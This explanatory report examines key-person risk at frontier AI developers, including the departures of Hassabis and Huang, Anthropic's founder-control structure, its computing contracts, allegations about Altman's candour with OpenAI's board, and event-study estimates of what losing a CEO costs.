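# What happens when the founding CEO of a frontier AI developer leaves

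## What is key-person risk, and who leads the frontier AI developers?

Key-person risk is the harm an organisation would suffer if a particular person left, died or was discredited. It exists in every industry, but it is especially serious in artificial intelligence because only a few companies, the frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and most of them are run by a founder who is closely identified with the company. Sam Altman leads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, which makes Claude. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which absorbed his AI start-up xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook.

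The question became pressing in 2026, when two of the industry's best-known founders left their posts within four months. Demis Hassabis gave up the top job at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called the change the biggest overhaul of AI executives since OpenAI's board briefly ousted Altman in 2023. Jensen Huang resigned in November from Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train their models, but its board reinstated him after eleven days, as Mint's *‘We will continue to grow’* reported.

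### Where the risk comes from

*Key Person Risk*, an entry in the online Open Risk Manual, describes the risk a firm faces when its knowledge, visibility, status or performance depends largely on one person. That person may leave, or may stay but stop performing or behaving as agreed. The entry classes this as a concentration risk, like a bank lending too much to a single borrower. It adds that firms seldom treat it as one because they rarely formally analyse the risks in their own organisation.

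The key person need not be a founder, or even the boss. Fred Foulkes, a management professor at Boston University, once sat on the board of a restaurant company that relied on its property expert (MacLellan, 2023, *Tesla, JPMorgan, Meta*). Carlos Ghosn, who ran the carmaking alliance of Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi, was a salaried manager. After he was arrested in 2018 for allegedly under-reporting his income, investors feared that nobody else could lead the alliance (Junco Chávez, 2018, *Key-person risk is alive and kicking in global business*, a summary of an article in The Economist).

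According to MacLellan, that article sorted the risk by its cause inside the company. One person may have too much control, or may be the only one whom others think talented enough for the job or who understands how a complicated business fits together. For an AI developer, it helps to sort the risk by what the company would lose if the founder left: authority, relationships or public identity.

Authority means the decisions that only this person can make. Some of it comes from legal rights, such as the outsized voting power that Zuckerberg's shares give him at Meta. Some comes from habit, because colleagues wait for the founder to settle arguments. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, relaying a New York Times investigation, describes Musk asking engineers to justify their use of AI chips and ranking revenue per chip above scores on capability tests.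 A board can quickly transfer the formal power to make such choices, but it is less certain that engineers would accept the same decisions from a newcomer. Authority also includes knowledge that only the founder has, because without it nobody else can make some decisions well.

Relationships are the ties to investors, business partners, staff and governments that depend on one person. They can take up much of a founder's week. In a message to staff made public in August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote that Hassabis had been spending a lot of his time on outside engagement. A signed contract stays in force after the person who negotiated it leaves, but many contracts can be ended early. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Google for $920 million a month, according to a June 2026 filing, and IBTimes UK notes that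 either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. A partner with this option can reconsider the agreement when the person it dealt with leaves.

Public identity is the extent to which outsiders equate the person with the company. Cleary Gottlieb's *Among the Many Risks Boards Manage, Don’t Forget CEO Risk*, a law firm's advice to directors, warns that shareholders and regulators may struggle to separate a chief executive's personal speech from the company's views. AI founders often make the separation harder. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on the day ChatGPT turned four, Altman posted on X about the need for limits on AI, and OpenAI published an essay on the same theme, credited to Altman, its president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself. In the essay, OpenAI promises never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control of the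 future. Anyone who trusted that promise because Altman signed it would have reason to ask whether it still held if he left.

Emmott (2022) notes that firms have long insured themselves against losing top executives through death, illness or injury. A payout covers some of the cost of the loss but cannot restore a partner's confidence. Emmott's main concern is the opposite danger, "Napoleonic founder" risk, in which nobody can restrain a star entrepreneur. Writing after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a plunge in Meta's share price and the turmoil at Twitter under Musk, he suggested that investors and lenders should perhaps charge a premium for this risk. According to Free Press Journal, Altman raised a similar concern in a post on 14 September 2026, naming the concentration of power in a single person or company as one of two ways AI progress could go very badly.

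These dangers trade off against each other. A company that makes its founder hard to remove is less likely to lose that founder suddenly, but more exposed if the founder's judgement fails.

Paroon Chadha, who heads the board-software firm OnBoard and whom MacLellan interviewed, thinks midsize companies are the most exposed to key-person risk. He says small companies know how thinly staffed they are, while large ones have shareholders, institutional investors and the press watching for the problem. His point about large companies applies better to Alphabet and Meta than to the younger developers. Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026, and OpenAI has yet to list, so for most of their history neither had public shareholders who could press the board about succession.

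### Boards, chief executives and controlling holders

Shareholders own a company's shares, a board of directors oversees the business, and a chief executive officer (CEO) runs it day to day. The board, led by a chair, appoints the CEO and can dismiss them, under rules that vary by company. Some companies make one person both chair and CEO, which creates a conflict that lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb consider easy to spot and manage, for instance by appointing a strong lead independent director who has no ties to management and can speak for the other directors.

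A controlling holder is a person or body with enough votes to choose most directors or decide most shareholder votes. Usually one holder can do both, but Anthropic splits these powers. Financial Express, citing the company's prospectus, reports that Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders, holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, while the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. People who buy Anthropic's ordinary shares vote with the remaining 49.9%.

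Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's operating company. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty gives directors a lawful reason to choose or reject a founder's successor on grounds other than the share price. The directors decide how much weight each interest deserves.

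Google DeepMind fits none of these descriptions neatly because it is a unit of Alphabet, and its head reports to Pichai. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* notes that the lab had not traditionally had a chair separate from its executive leadership. Hassabis's current title of chair therefore doesn't imply that he leads a board and can replace the chief executive.

A founding CEO is a chief executive who founded or co-founded the company or lab. A hired CEO has the same formal job, but takes authority from the board that appointed them and joins an organisation that already runs without them. A founder has often picked the early directors, recruited the senior staff and kept a large stake, though not every founder has all of these advantages. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, as Observer recounts, and Hassabis went on leading it for twelve years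 inside a company he did not control. *When founders lose control* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 but became its CEO only in 2019.

### Five ways a founder goes

A founder can leave the top post by being fired, resigning under pressure, moving to another post, or accepting an offer elsewhere, or because of illness or death. The type of departure affects who chooses the timing, how long the board has to prepare, and whether the founder will still be available to the successor.

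OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with its directors. A board that fires its CEO can at least choose the day and line up a replacement beforehand.

When a founder resigns under pressure, other people have largely made the decision. Mathur describes how Travis Kalanick stepped down as CEO of the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2017 after five major investors demanded it. Adam Neumann stepped down as CEO of the office-space company WeWork in September 2019, after a planned stock listing raised questions about his management and revealed a loss of about $1.6 billion on revenue of about $1.8 billion. Huang's resignation probably belongs in this group because it came during a board investigation, though Nvidia gave no reason for it.

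Hassabis moved to another post, as did Reed Hastings, the founder of the streaming company Netflix. Hastings became executive chairman in January 2023 after what he called many years of board discussions about succession. A founder's continued presence suits a successor who wants advice but may be awkward for one who wants to change course.

Other founders leave because a larger company hires them away. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, left Google in 2022 to co-found the start-up Inflection AI. In March 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recruited him to head Microsoft AI. In such cases the outside employer determines the timing, and the board losing its founder may have little bargaining power.

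Illness and death allow the least preparation, and can leave the founder unable to advise anyone. Steve Jobs resigned as Apple's chief executive in August 2011 and died that October. MacLellan cites him as a leader people thought irreplaceable until his successor, Tim Cook, proved himself. The nearest recent case at a frontier developer involves a deputy. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's second-ranking executive, left in July 2026 after a leave of absence for health reasons but remains an adviser, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

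The category of a departure is not always clear or fixed. A CEO who appears to have been promoted may have been forced out. Neumann remained chairman of WeWork for some weeks after he stopped running it. Altman and Huang both returned to office within two weeks, so a departure that looks final on the day may turn out to be temporary.

### Who leads in December 2026

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except where a row states an earlier date.

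| Developer | Who leads | Founder? | In post since | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, CEO | Co-founder | 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 | Same CEO; his deputy left in July 2026 and co-founder Greg Brockman took on a wider role |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, CEO | Co-founder | 2021 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | No; joined in 2012 | August 2026 | Succeeded co-founder Demis Hassabis, CEO since 2010 |
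| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk, CEO of SpaceX; Michael Nicolls, president of its AI division | Musk yes, Nicolls no | Musk: 2002 at SpaceX, 2023 at xAI | xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, CEO | Co-founder | 2004 | Same CEO; Alexandr Wang, hired from the start-up Scale AI, took charge of AI work in 2025 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng, CEO | Founder | 2023 | None up to 2025 |
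| Moonshot AI (China) | Yang Zhilin, CEO | Co-founder | 2023 | None up to 2025 |

Musk's AI business goes by several names in accounts of 2026. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that it took that name in July, five months after the merger. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's call for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). Musk is also an older example of a key person who stays at a company but may have too little time for it. In early 2023, when he was running Twitter, SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, a Tesla shareholder proposed that the board maintain a key-person risk report on him, MacLellan writes.

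Job titles also don't always show who runs a company. Altman remains OpenAI's CEO, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on reporting by The Verge, says Brockman runs the company from day to day. The executives around them have changed quickly. Besides Simo, the former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and the chief revenue officer Denise Dresser announced their exits in the summer of 2026. One of Axios' sources considered the departures a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. Even if that is right, OpenAI lost several of the executives who knew the business best and might have kept it stable in an emergency.

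Google DeepMind is the only developer in the table not led by a founder, and it no longer has a CEO. Fortune (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu runs it as a senior vice president under Pichai. He joined the lab before Google bought it, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. No other developer in the table has yet made a lasting handover from a founding CEO to a successor, and Google DeepMind did so within a parent company whose own chief executive stayed in place.

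## What depends on a founding CEO?

When Hassabis gave up the top job at Google DeepMind, Alphabet kept funding the lab and Pichai kept running Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to support them. Their chief executives help raise money, attract researchers, deal with governments, settle internal disputes and speak for the company in public. A sudden departure could disrupt all of this work at once.

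The most detailed document on the subject is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October before listing its shares. A company must use its prospectus to warn investors about anything that could seriously harm its business. Anthropic's warnings fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

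The State of AI, an industry website, stresses that these disclosures carry more weight than marketing because managers are legally liable for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers most of any such filing repetitive boilerplate. A listed risk shows that managers thought investors should know about it, but it doesn't show how likely the risk is.

### Money and computing power

Altman's pursuit of Microsoft shows how much one negotiator can matter. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells the story from a book by the journalist Karen Hao based on interviews with about 260 people. Altman began courting Microsoft's chief executive in 2018. Several Microsoft executives agreed to an initial investment, but Bill Gates still objected. OpenAI showed him an AI that played video games and a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube, but neither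 impressed him. He wanted a research assistant that could read books, understand scientific ideas and answer questions. Partly to win him over, OpenAI's researchers decided to train a larger successor to their language model GPT-2. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

Altman kept the Microsoft deal alive, but it also depended on researchers who could build what Gates wanted. Afterwards, some members of Dario Amodei's team, then still at OpenAI, thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them. If only one person knows what the company has promised an investor, a successor has to find out before negotiating anything new.

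Anthropic's commitments are far larger than that first Microsoft deal. The table lists the biggest computing contracts that thezvi and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* cite from the prospectus and its draft.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs into 2029; about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity |
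| Google | $111 billion | Payable regardless of actual usage |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036; payable regardless of actual usage |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Rental of Nvidia chips through 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Payable regardless of actual usage |

These contracts come to about $458 billion. Estimates of the total vary depending on what they include. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts future leases of computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) cites nearly $900 billion in spending commitments from an amended filing, most of them extending into the 2030s.

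These bills would still be due after a founder left, but the income that pays them could fall. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic charges customers mostly for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue without long-term contracts, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). They could cut their spending quickly if they lost confidence in the company.

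At full capacity, the SpaceXAI contract alone costs about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's $35 billion in revenue for the twelve months to September 2026. But revenue was growing fast, reaching $16.8 billion in the last three of those months, and thezvi notes that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic could probably keep paying through a leadership crisis lasting weeks. A loss of confidence lasting a year or more would be much more dangerous, because the company signed its contracts on the assumption that it would keep growing.

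Lenders and investors must also decide how much to trust management's account of that growth. Scherer, who wanted the regulator to block the listing, points out that Anthropic's 2026 results had not been formally audited. A new chief executive would have to vouch for figures and forecasts their predecessor presented.

### Recruiting and keeping researchers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and thezvi calculates that its annual revenue was more than $6.6 million per employee. The company lists failure to keep key staff among the risks in its prospectus.

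At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pioneered the project that produced GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. He and six colleagues then left after disagreements about how to build AI, and founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's chief rival. A board that loses a founder may therefore also lose a group of researchers, and later have to compete with them.

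Not every employee joins or stays because of the founder. Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, resigned that September. The State of AI reports that he considered the safety work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors pressed ahead. Amodei was still in charge, so keeping the founder was not enough to keep Coxon. For colleagues who joined for the same reason, a successor's views on safety might matter more than whether the successor had founded a company.

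### Dealing with governments

Amodei has argued with governments and competitors in his own name. Big Technology reports that he wrote in the New York Times against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation and called for controls on chip exports to China, for which Huang publicly rebuked him.

The disputes became more damaging in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel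 upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

If Amodei left during such a dispute, officials might see his departure as a chance to reopen the terms. His successor would take over the lawsuit but might be less convinced that Anthropic should refuse. A successor with no history of public quarrels might also settle more easily. Whether people saw that as damage would depend on whether they thought Anthropic was right to refuse.

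The dispute had not ended all contact. A photograph with Scherer's article shows Amodei outside the White House on 29 September, watching Trump brief the press after a meeting on AI.

### Settling disputes inside the company

Researchers want computing capacity for experiments, product teams want it for customers, and safety staff may want to delay a release that both other groups are waiting for. When they cannot agree, the decision often goes to the chief executive.

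Anthropic tells investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may judge wrongly. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives examples of choices that cost the company sales. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. It also chose not to develop image and video generators, to save the computing capacity for research and safety.

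A new CEO may find such choices harder to defend. Colleagues who accepted the founder's refusal could ask the successor to reconsider, especially if sales were falling. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A change of CEO would also test that authority, whatever the written rules for safety approval.

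### Standing for the company in public

Nolan's headline lists Amodei's reputation, human extinction and the Pentagon dispute as risks that Anthropic discloses to investors. The company's concern about his reputation is understandable given his public predictions. Nolan reports that Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI will destroy humanity. In 2025 he predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Boston 25 News reports that in September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

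These statements help persuade people that Anthropic takes the dangers seriously, but they can also offend customers, officials and other companies. Anthropic warns that people may object to its positions on political and social questions, or to its failure to take one. If Amodei were discredited, outsiders might doubt the company's safety claims as well as his own. If he left, no colleague would have the same public record, although some are well known. Chris Olah, another co-founder, recently met Pope Leo, for example.

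Being the public face of AI has also become physically dangerous. Digital threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026, according to the security firm Liferaft (cited in Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). Prosecutors charged a man with throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home in April; he has pleaded not guilty.

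Anthropic spent $2.75 million on protecting Amodei in 2025 and $1.29 million on protecting his sister Daniela, its president. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, quotes the board's finding of "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns". Meta spent about $25 million on protecting Zuckerberg, including private flights. Guards make a sudden death less likely but do not prepare the company for one.

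### The founder who stays

The same dependencies make misconduct by the CEO harder to deal with. If investors, staff and officials all rely on one person, directors have a reason to tolerate behaviour they would punish in anyone else.

OpenAI's directors had serious complaints about Altman before they fired him. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, compiled about 70 pages of memos about Altman and Brockman. Ronan Farrow, one of the reporters, also described how Altman allegedly told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

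Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem under oath in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who owns a competing AI business, but she risked a perjury charge if she lied, which gives her account more weight than an anonymous complaint.

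According to the New Yorker, directors pressed Altman after his firing to admit a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he did not recall saying this. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi judged the article mostly fair but thought it tended to make events look suspicious.

A founder's conduct can drive away staff and customers even when the CEO doesn't change. In *Sam Altman’s greed and dishonesty are finally catching up to him*, Marcus described a growing boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026. He blamed Altman for voicing support for Amodei in the Pentagon dispute while negotiating OpenAI's own deal. Marcus has long criticised Altman and gave no measure of how many customers left.

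The harm at Meta is easier to put a dollar figure on. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. The shareholders could not force Zuckerberg to listen because of his voting power.

Removing a founder can also be hard for practical reasons. As Nvidia's board prepared to remove Huang amid a scandal over his personal relationships, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *AI #194* that the board would struggle. Huang had more than 50 direct reports and no succession plan, which Mowshowitz took to be a deliberate attempt to make himself impossible to fire. That motive is hard to prove, but whatever the reason, any successor would have had to take over dozens of executives used to bringing their decisions to Huang. His quick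 reinstatement is consistent with the prediction but does not prove it.

If OpenAI's board removed Altman again, it would face a different difficulty, because the obvious person to keep the company running would be Brockman, the other subject of Sutskever's memos.

### Can safety rest on trust in founders?

Toner, who voted to fire Altman in 2023, argued in November 2026 that a safety plan fails if it rests on trust in one person. Even a trustworthy founder may die, make a serious mistake or hand over to someone with different priorities. Murati made a related point to the New Yorker: "We need institutions worthy of the power they wield."

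Anthropic defends a different approach, which gives its seven co-founders lasting control of most shareholder votes. In its prospectus, it describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. The case for this arrangement is that ordinary shareholders with control might push for faster releases and more profitable products, and people who left OpenAI partly over safety are more likely to resist.

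Some of the company's record supports this view. Its leaders refused the military's terms at considerable cost and gave up products they could have sold. But they did so before the listing, when Founder LLC did not yet hold its special share. Those decisions are evidence of what the founders wanted, but do not show that they needed 50.1% of the vote to act on it, or that they would make the same choices with public shareholders watching the share price.

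The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that investors must trust the seven founders to always do the right thing. Public shareholders can still vote, so the column goes too far in saying they have no voice, but the founders can outvote them on ordinary matters. Anthropic can point to the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, which suggests that money is not their main motive. Dina notes, however, that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, so investors must also trust the founders to keep it.

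OpenAI's experience supports Toner's warning but also shows how difficult the alternative is. Its board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, yet he was back within days. A former OpenAI researcher told the New Yorker that Altman had a habit of creating rules that constrained him on paper and later getting around them. An institution can replace trust in a founder only if staff, investors and business partners will accept its decisions when the founder objects.

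Anthropic's best reply is that its plan relies on seven people. Reuters contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Musk. Founder LLC decides by majority vote, and no co-founder's stake dominates. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* reports that five of them each own slightly more shares than Amodei, who has about 240.6 million. Tom Brown has the most, about 244 million. The co-founders also do different jobs. Brown oversees computing infrastructure, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, and Jack Clark is head of public benefit. If Amodei died suddenly, six people who know the company well would still control the founders' vote.

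A group like this protects well against losing one member's knowledge or authority, but less well against a mistake that all seven share. They worked at the same company and left it over the same disagreement, and two of them are siblings. They have stayed together for five years, which is a sign of stability, but outsiders have never seen them handle a serious split. Amodei's influence is somewhat greater than his own stake suggests because, according to Dina, he can vote shares that other people give to two charity funds. Any four of the seven could still outvote him within Founder LLC. Investors and the public have to trust that the others would do so if he wanted to release a model they thought unsafe.

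## How much does losing a CEO cost, as far as it can be measured?

When the CEO of a listed company leaves unexpectedly, investors revalue the whole business within minutes. Economists use the change in share price to estimate what the CEO was worth to shareholders, compared with the successor investors expect. If investors expect someone equally good, the price may hardly move, however much the CEO contributed. Individual losses, such as a partner's confidence or a researcher's loyalty, have no market price of their own.

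### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moved beyond how it would probably have moved without the news. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, applied this method to chief executives who died unexpectedly. They estimated how each share normally moved with the market, using daily returns from about a year before the death up to 30 trading days before it. The 30-day gap helps to keep rumours about the event out of the estimate.

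In its usual form, this step produces two numbers. Beta (β) is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. Alpha (α) is its average daily return when the market doesn't move at all. On the day of the event, the researcher uses both numbers and the market's return that day (Rm) to predict the share's return, then subtracts the prediction from the actual return (R):

AR = R − (α + β × Rm)

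The remainder, AR, is the abnormal return. Suppose a share with a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%. The model predicts a fall of 3%, so the abnormal return is −2%. If the company was worth $100 billion the day before, its shareholders lost $2 billion more than the model predicted.

A cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. It includes price reactions to news that leaked early or that investors took time to absorb.

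### Nvidia's fall and recovery

Nvidia's shares closed at $173.73 on Wednesday 11 November 2026, the day before Huang resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*. They opened 14% lower on Thursday but were down only about 4% around midday, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN. Finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 12* (2026) recorded a closing price of $166.19, a fall of 4.34%, on a day when the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 0.35%.

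If Nvidia's alpha was zero and its beta was 1, its abnormal return was −4.34% minus −0.35%, or −3.99%. With a beta of 2, it would be −3.64%. Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash* (2026) gives a market value of $4.01 trillion at the close, after a loss of $182 billion, which implies a value of about $4.19 trillion before the fall. The abnormal loss was therefore between roughly $153 billion and $167 billion. At the day's lowest price, $148.80, the unadjusted loss was about $600 billion, more than three times the unadjusted loss at the close.

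The choice of beta made little difference that day because the market barely moved. It is harder to tell how much of the loss Huang's departure caused, because investors had known about the scandal for two weeks. The shares had already fallen by as much as 8% on the Monday, the day after he admitted an affair, and anyone who thought he might have to go could have sold then. Nobody knows how likely investors thought his departure was, but if they had put the chance at 50%, the fall on the day he left would reflect only half of the cost they expected. A 4% fall would then imply a full cost of 8%.

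Other news, by contrast, probably makes the estimate too high. On Wednesday evening, investors learned of an alleged second relationship, with an executive who reported to Huang. Nvidia also faced a lawsuit, and members of Congress wanted to question him. Some of Thursday's fall probably reflects the cost of the scandal, which Nvidia would have borne even if he had stayed.

Subtracting the market's return also removes a little of the effect being measured when the company is large enough to move the market. Nvidia's early fall dragged down the wider market, as Cybernews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* noted. If Nvidia made up 6% of the S&P 500, for example, its 4.34% loss would by itself have lowered the index by about 0.26%, or three quarters of that day's decline.

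Comparing Nvidia with other chipmakers would not solve this problem, because investors moved money to its competitors. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) gained 5.9% and Broadcom 5.5%, while an index of chip companies fell only 0.5%, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Resigns, Stocks End Lower as AI Trade Rattled*. Peter Tuz, an investment manager quoted there, said the competitors' gains had offset some of Nvidia's losses. Investors who owned shares across the whole industry therefore lost much less from Huang's resignation than those who owned only Nvidia.

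The next three weeks were more dramatic. The table's prices for 17, 18 and 19 November and 4 December come from finanzen.at's daily reports. The price for 20 November comes from Business Today's *'I am honoured to return to NVIDIA'*, and the price for 23 November comes from WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

| Date | Nvidia's close | Change on the day | S&P 500 | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
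| 12 November | $166.19 | −4.34% | −0.35% | Huang resigns |
| 17 November | $155.46 | −0.44% | −1.03% | Investors await quarterly results |
| 18 November | $150.96 | −2.89% | −0.23% | Results are strong, but the chair and interim CEO rule out Huang's return |
| 19 November | $145.98 | −3.30% | −2.02% | Worries about leadership and AI spending |
| 20 November | $125.53 | −14.0% | n/a | Anthropic's shares also fall, by 9% |
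| 23 November | $165.05 | +31.5% | n/a | The board reinstates Huang |
| 4 December | $138.81 | −7.81% | −1.49% | Fears of a late regulatory filing and doubts about AI spending |

Between the market closes on 11 and 19 November, Nvidia's shares fell 16% and the S&P 500 fell 5.8%. The abnormal loss over those six trading days was about 10% assuming a beta of 1, but only about 4% assuming a beta of 2. A longer window gives investors time to digest the news, but it makes the estimate depend much more on the model and more likely to reflect unrelated events.

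Huang's return was almost the same experiment in reverse. The shares rose 31.5% in a day, which added about $950 billion to the company's value. Taken literally, this would make his presence worth several times what his resignation had seemed to cost.

The closing prices partly explain the gap. On Huang's return, the shares closed at $165.05, almost exactly where they had closed on the day he resigned. The rise reversed the losses of the week after he resigned, when the board had refused to take him back and AI shares had fallen widely. President Trump also said his administration had assured Nvidia that it had no national security concerns about Huang's return, and investors may have valued that assurance as much as the return itself. AMD and Broadcom rose by about 4% too, which suggests that part of the rally had little to do with who ran Nvidia.

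By 4 December, the shares were a fifth below their price on the eve of the resignation. Huang was back in charge by then, so his absence can't explain that loss.

### Why Alphabet's fall has no single cause

Alphabet's shares also fell when Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind on 5 August. 刘 and 吕 (2026) reported in *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元* that the shares fell by more than 5% at one point and closed just over 4% down, reducing Alphabet's market value by more than $180 billion. This movement during the day probably explains why a Reuters report in The Indian Express put the drop at 4%, while Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, put it at around 5%.

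An event study cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news about the same company on the same day, although it can subtract the market's movement. On the day investors learned of Hassabis's move, they also learned that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to found a start-up with three other senior engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Alphabet did not explain why the changes coincided.

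A 4% loss could mean that Hassabis's move and the four departures cost 2% each, or that the departures cost 5% and investors welcomed the new leadership, adding 1%. The second is plausible. Reuters' source said senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses, cheered Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they expected him to focure more on products. Asked about the upheaval, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management said that losing the four engineers would "leave a mark for some time".

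Hassabis, by contrast, was staying at Alphabet. 刘 and 吕 write that he had already been handing daily management of Google's Gemini models to Kavukcuoglu, so investors may have learned little from the formal handover. The reshuffle may also have made them worry more about Gemini's flagship model, which had missed its planned June launch. Attributing the $180 billion to the loss of Hassabis is therefore a guess.

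### What happens when a CEO dies or falls ill

Researchers try to study departures that nobody chose, because boards often fire a CEO when the company is already in trouble, and a planned retirement surprises few people. In a 2003 study of 202 internet companies, Noam Wasserman found that a company became more likely to replace its founding CEO after it finished developing its product or raised new money. Comparing such companies with those that kept their founders would therefore confuse the effect of the new CEO with the effect of reaching these milestones.

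Sudden deaths avoid both problems, because the board did not decide them and investors did not expect them. An early study by Johnson and three co-authors (1985) covered 33 CEOs and 20 other executives who died suddenly. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023), which reviews this research, reports that share prices in that study rose by an average of 0.40% on the day of the announcement.

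Quigley and colleagues gathered a much larger sample. They started with 2,099 deaths of American executives between 1950 and 2009 and narrowed the list to 240 CEOs of public companies who died unexpectedly. The average abnormal return on the day was −0.92%.

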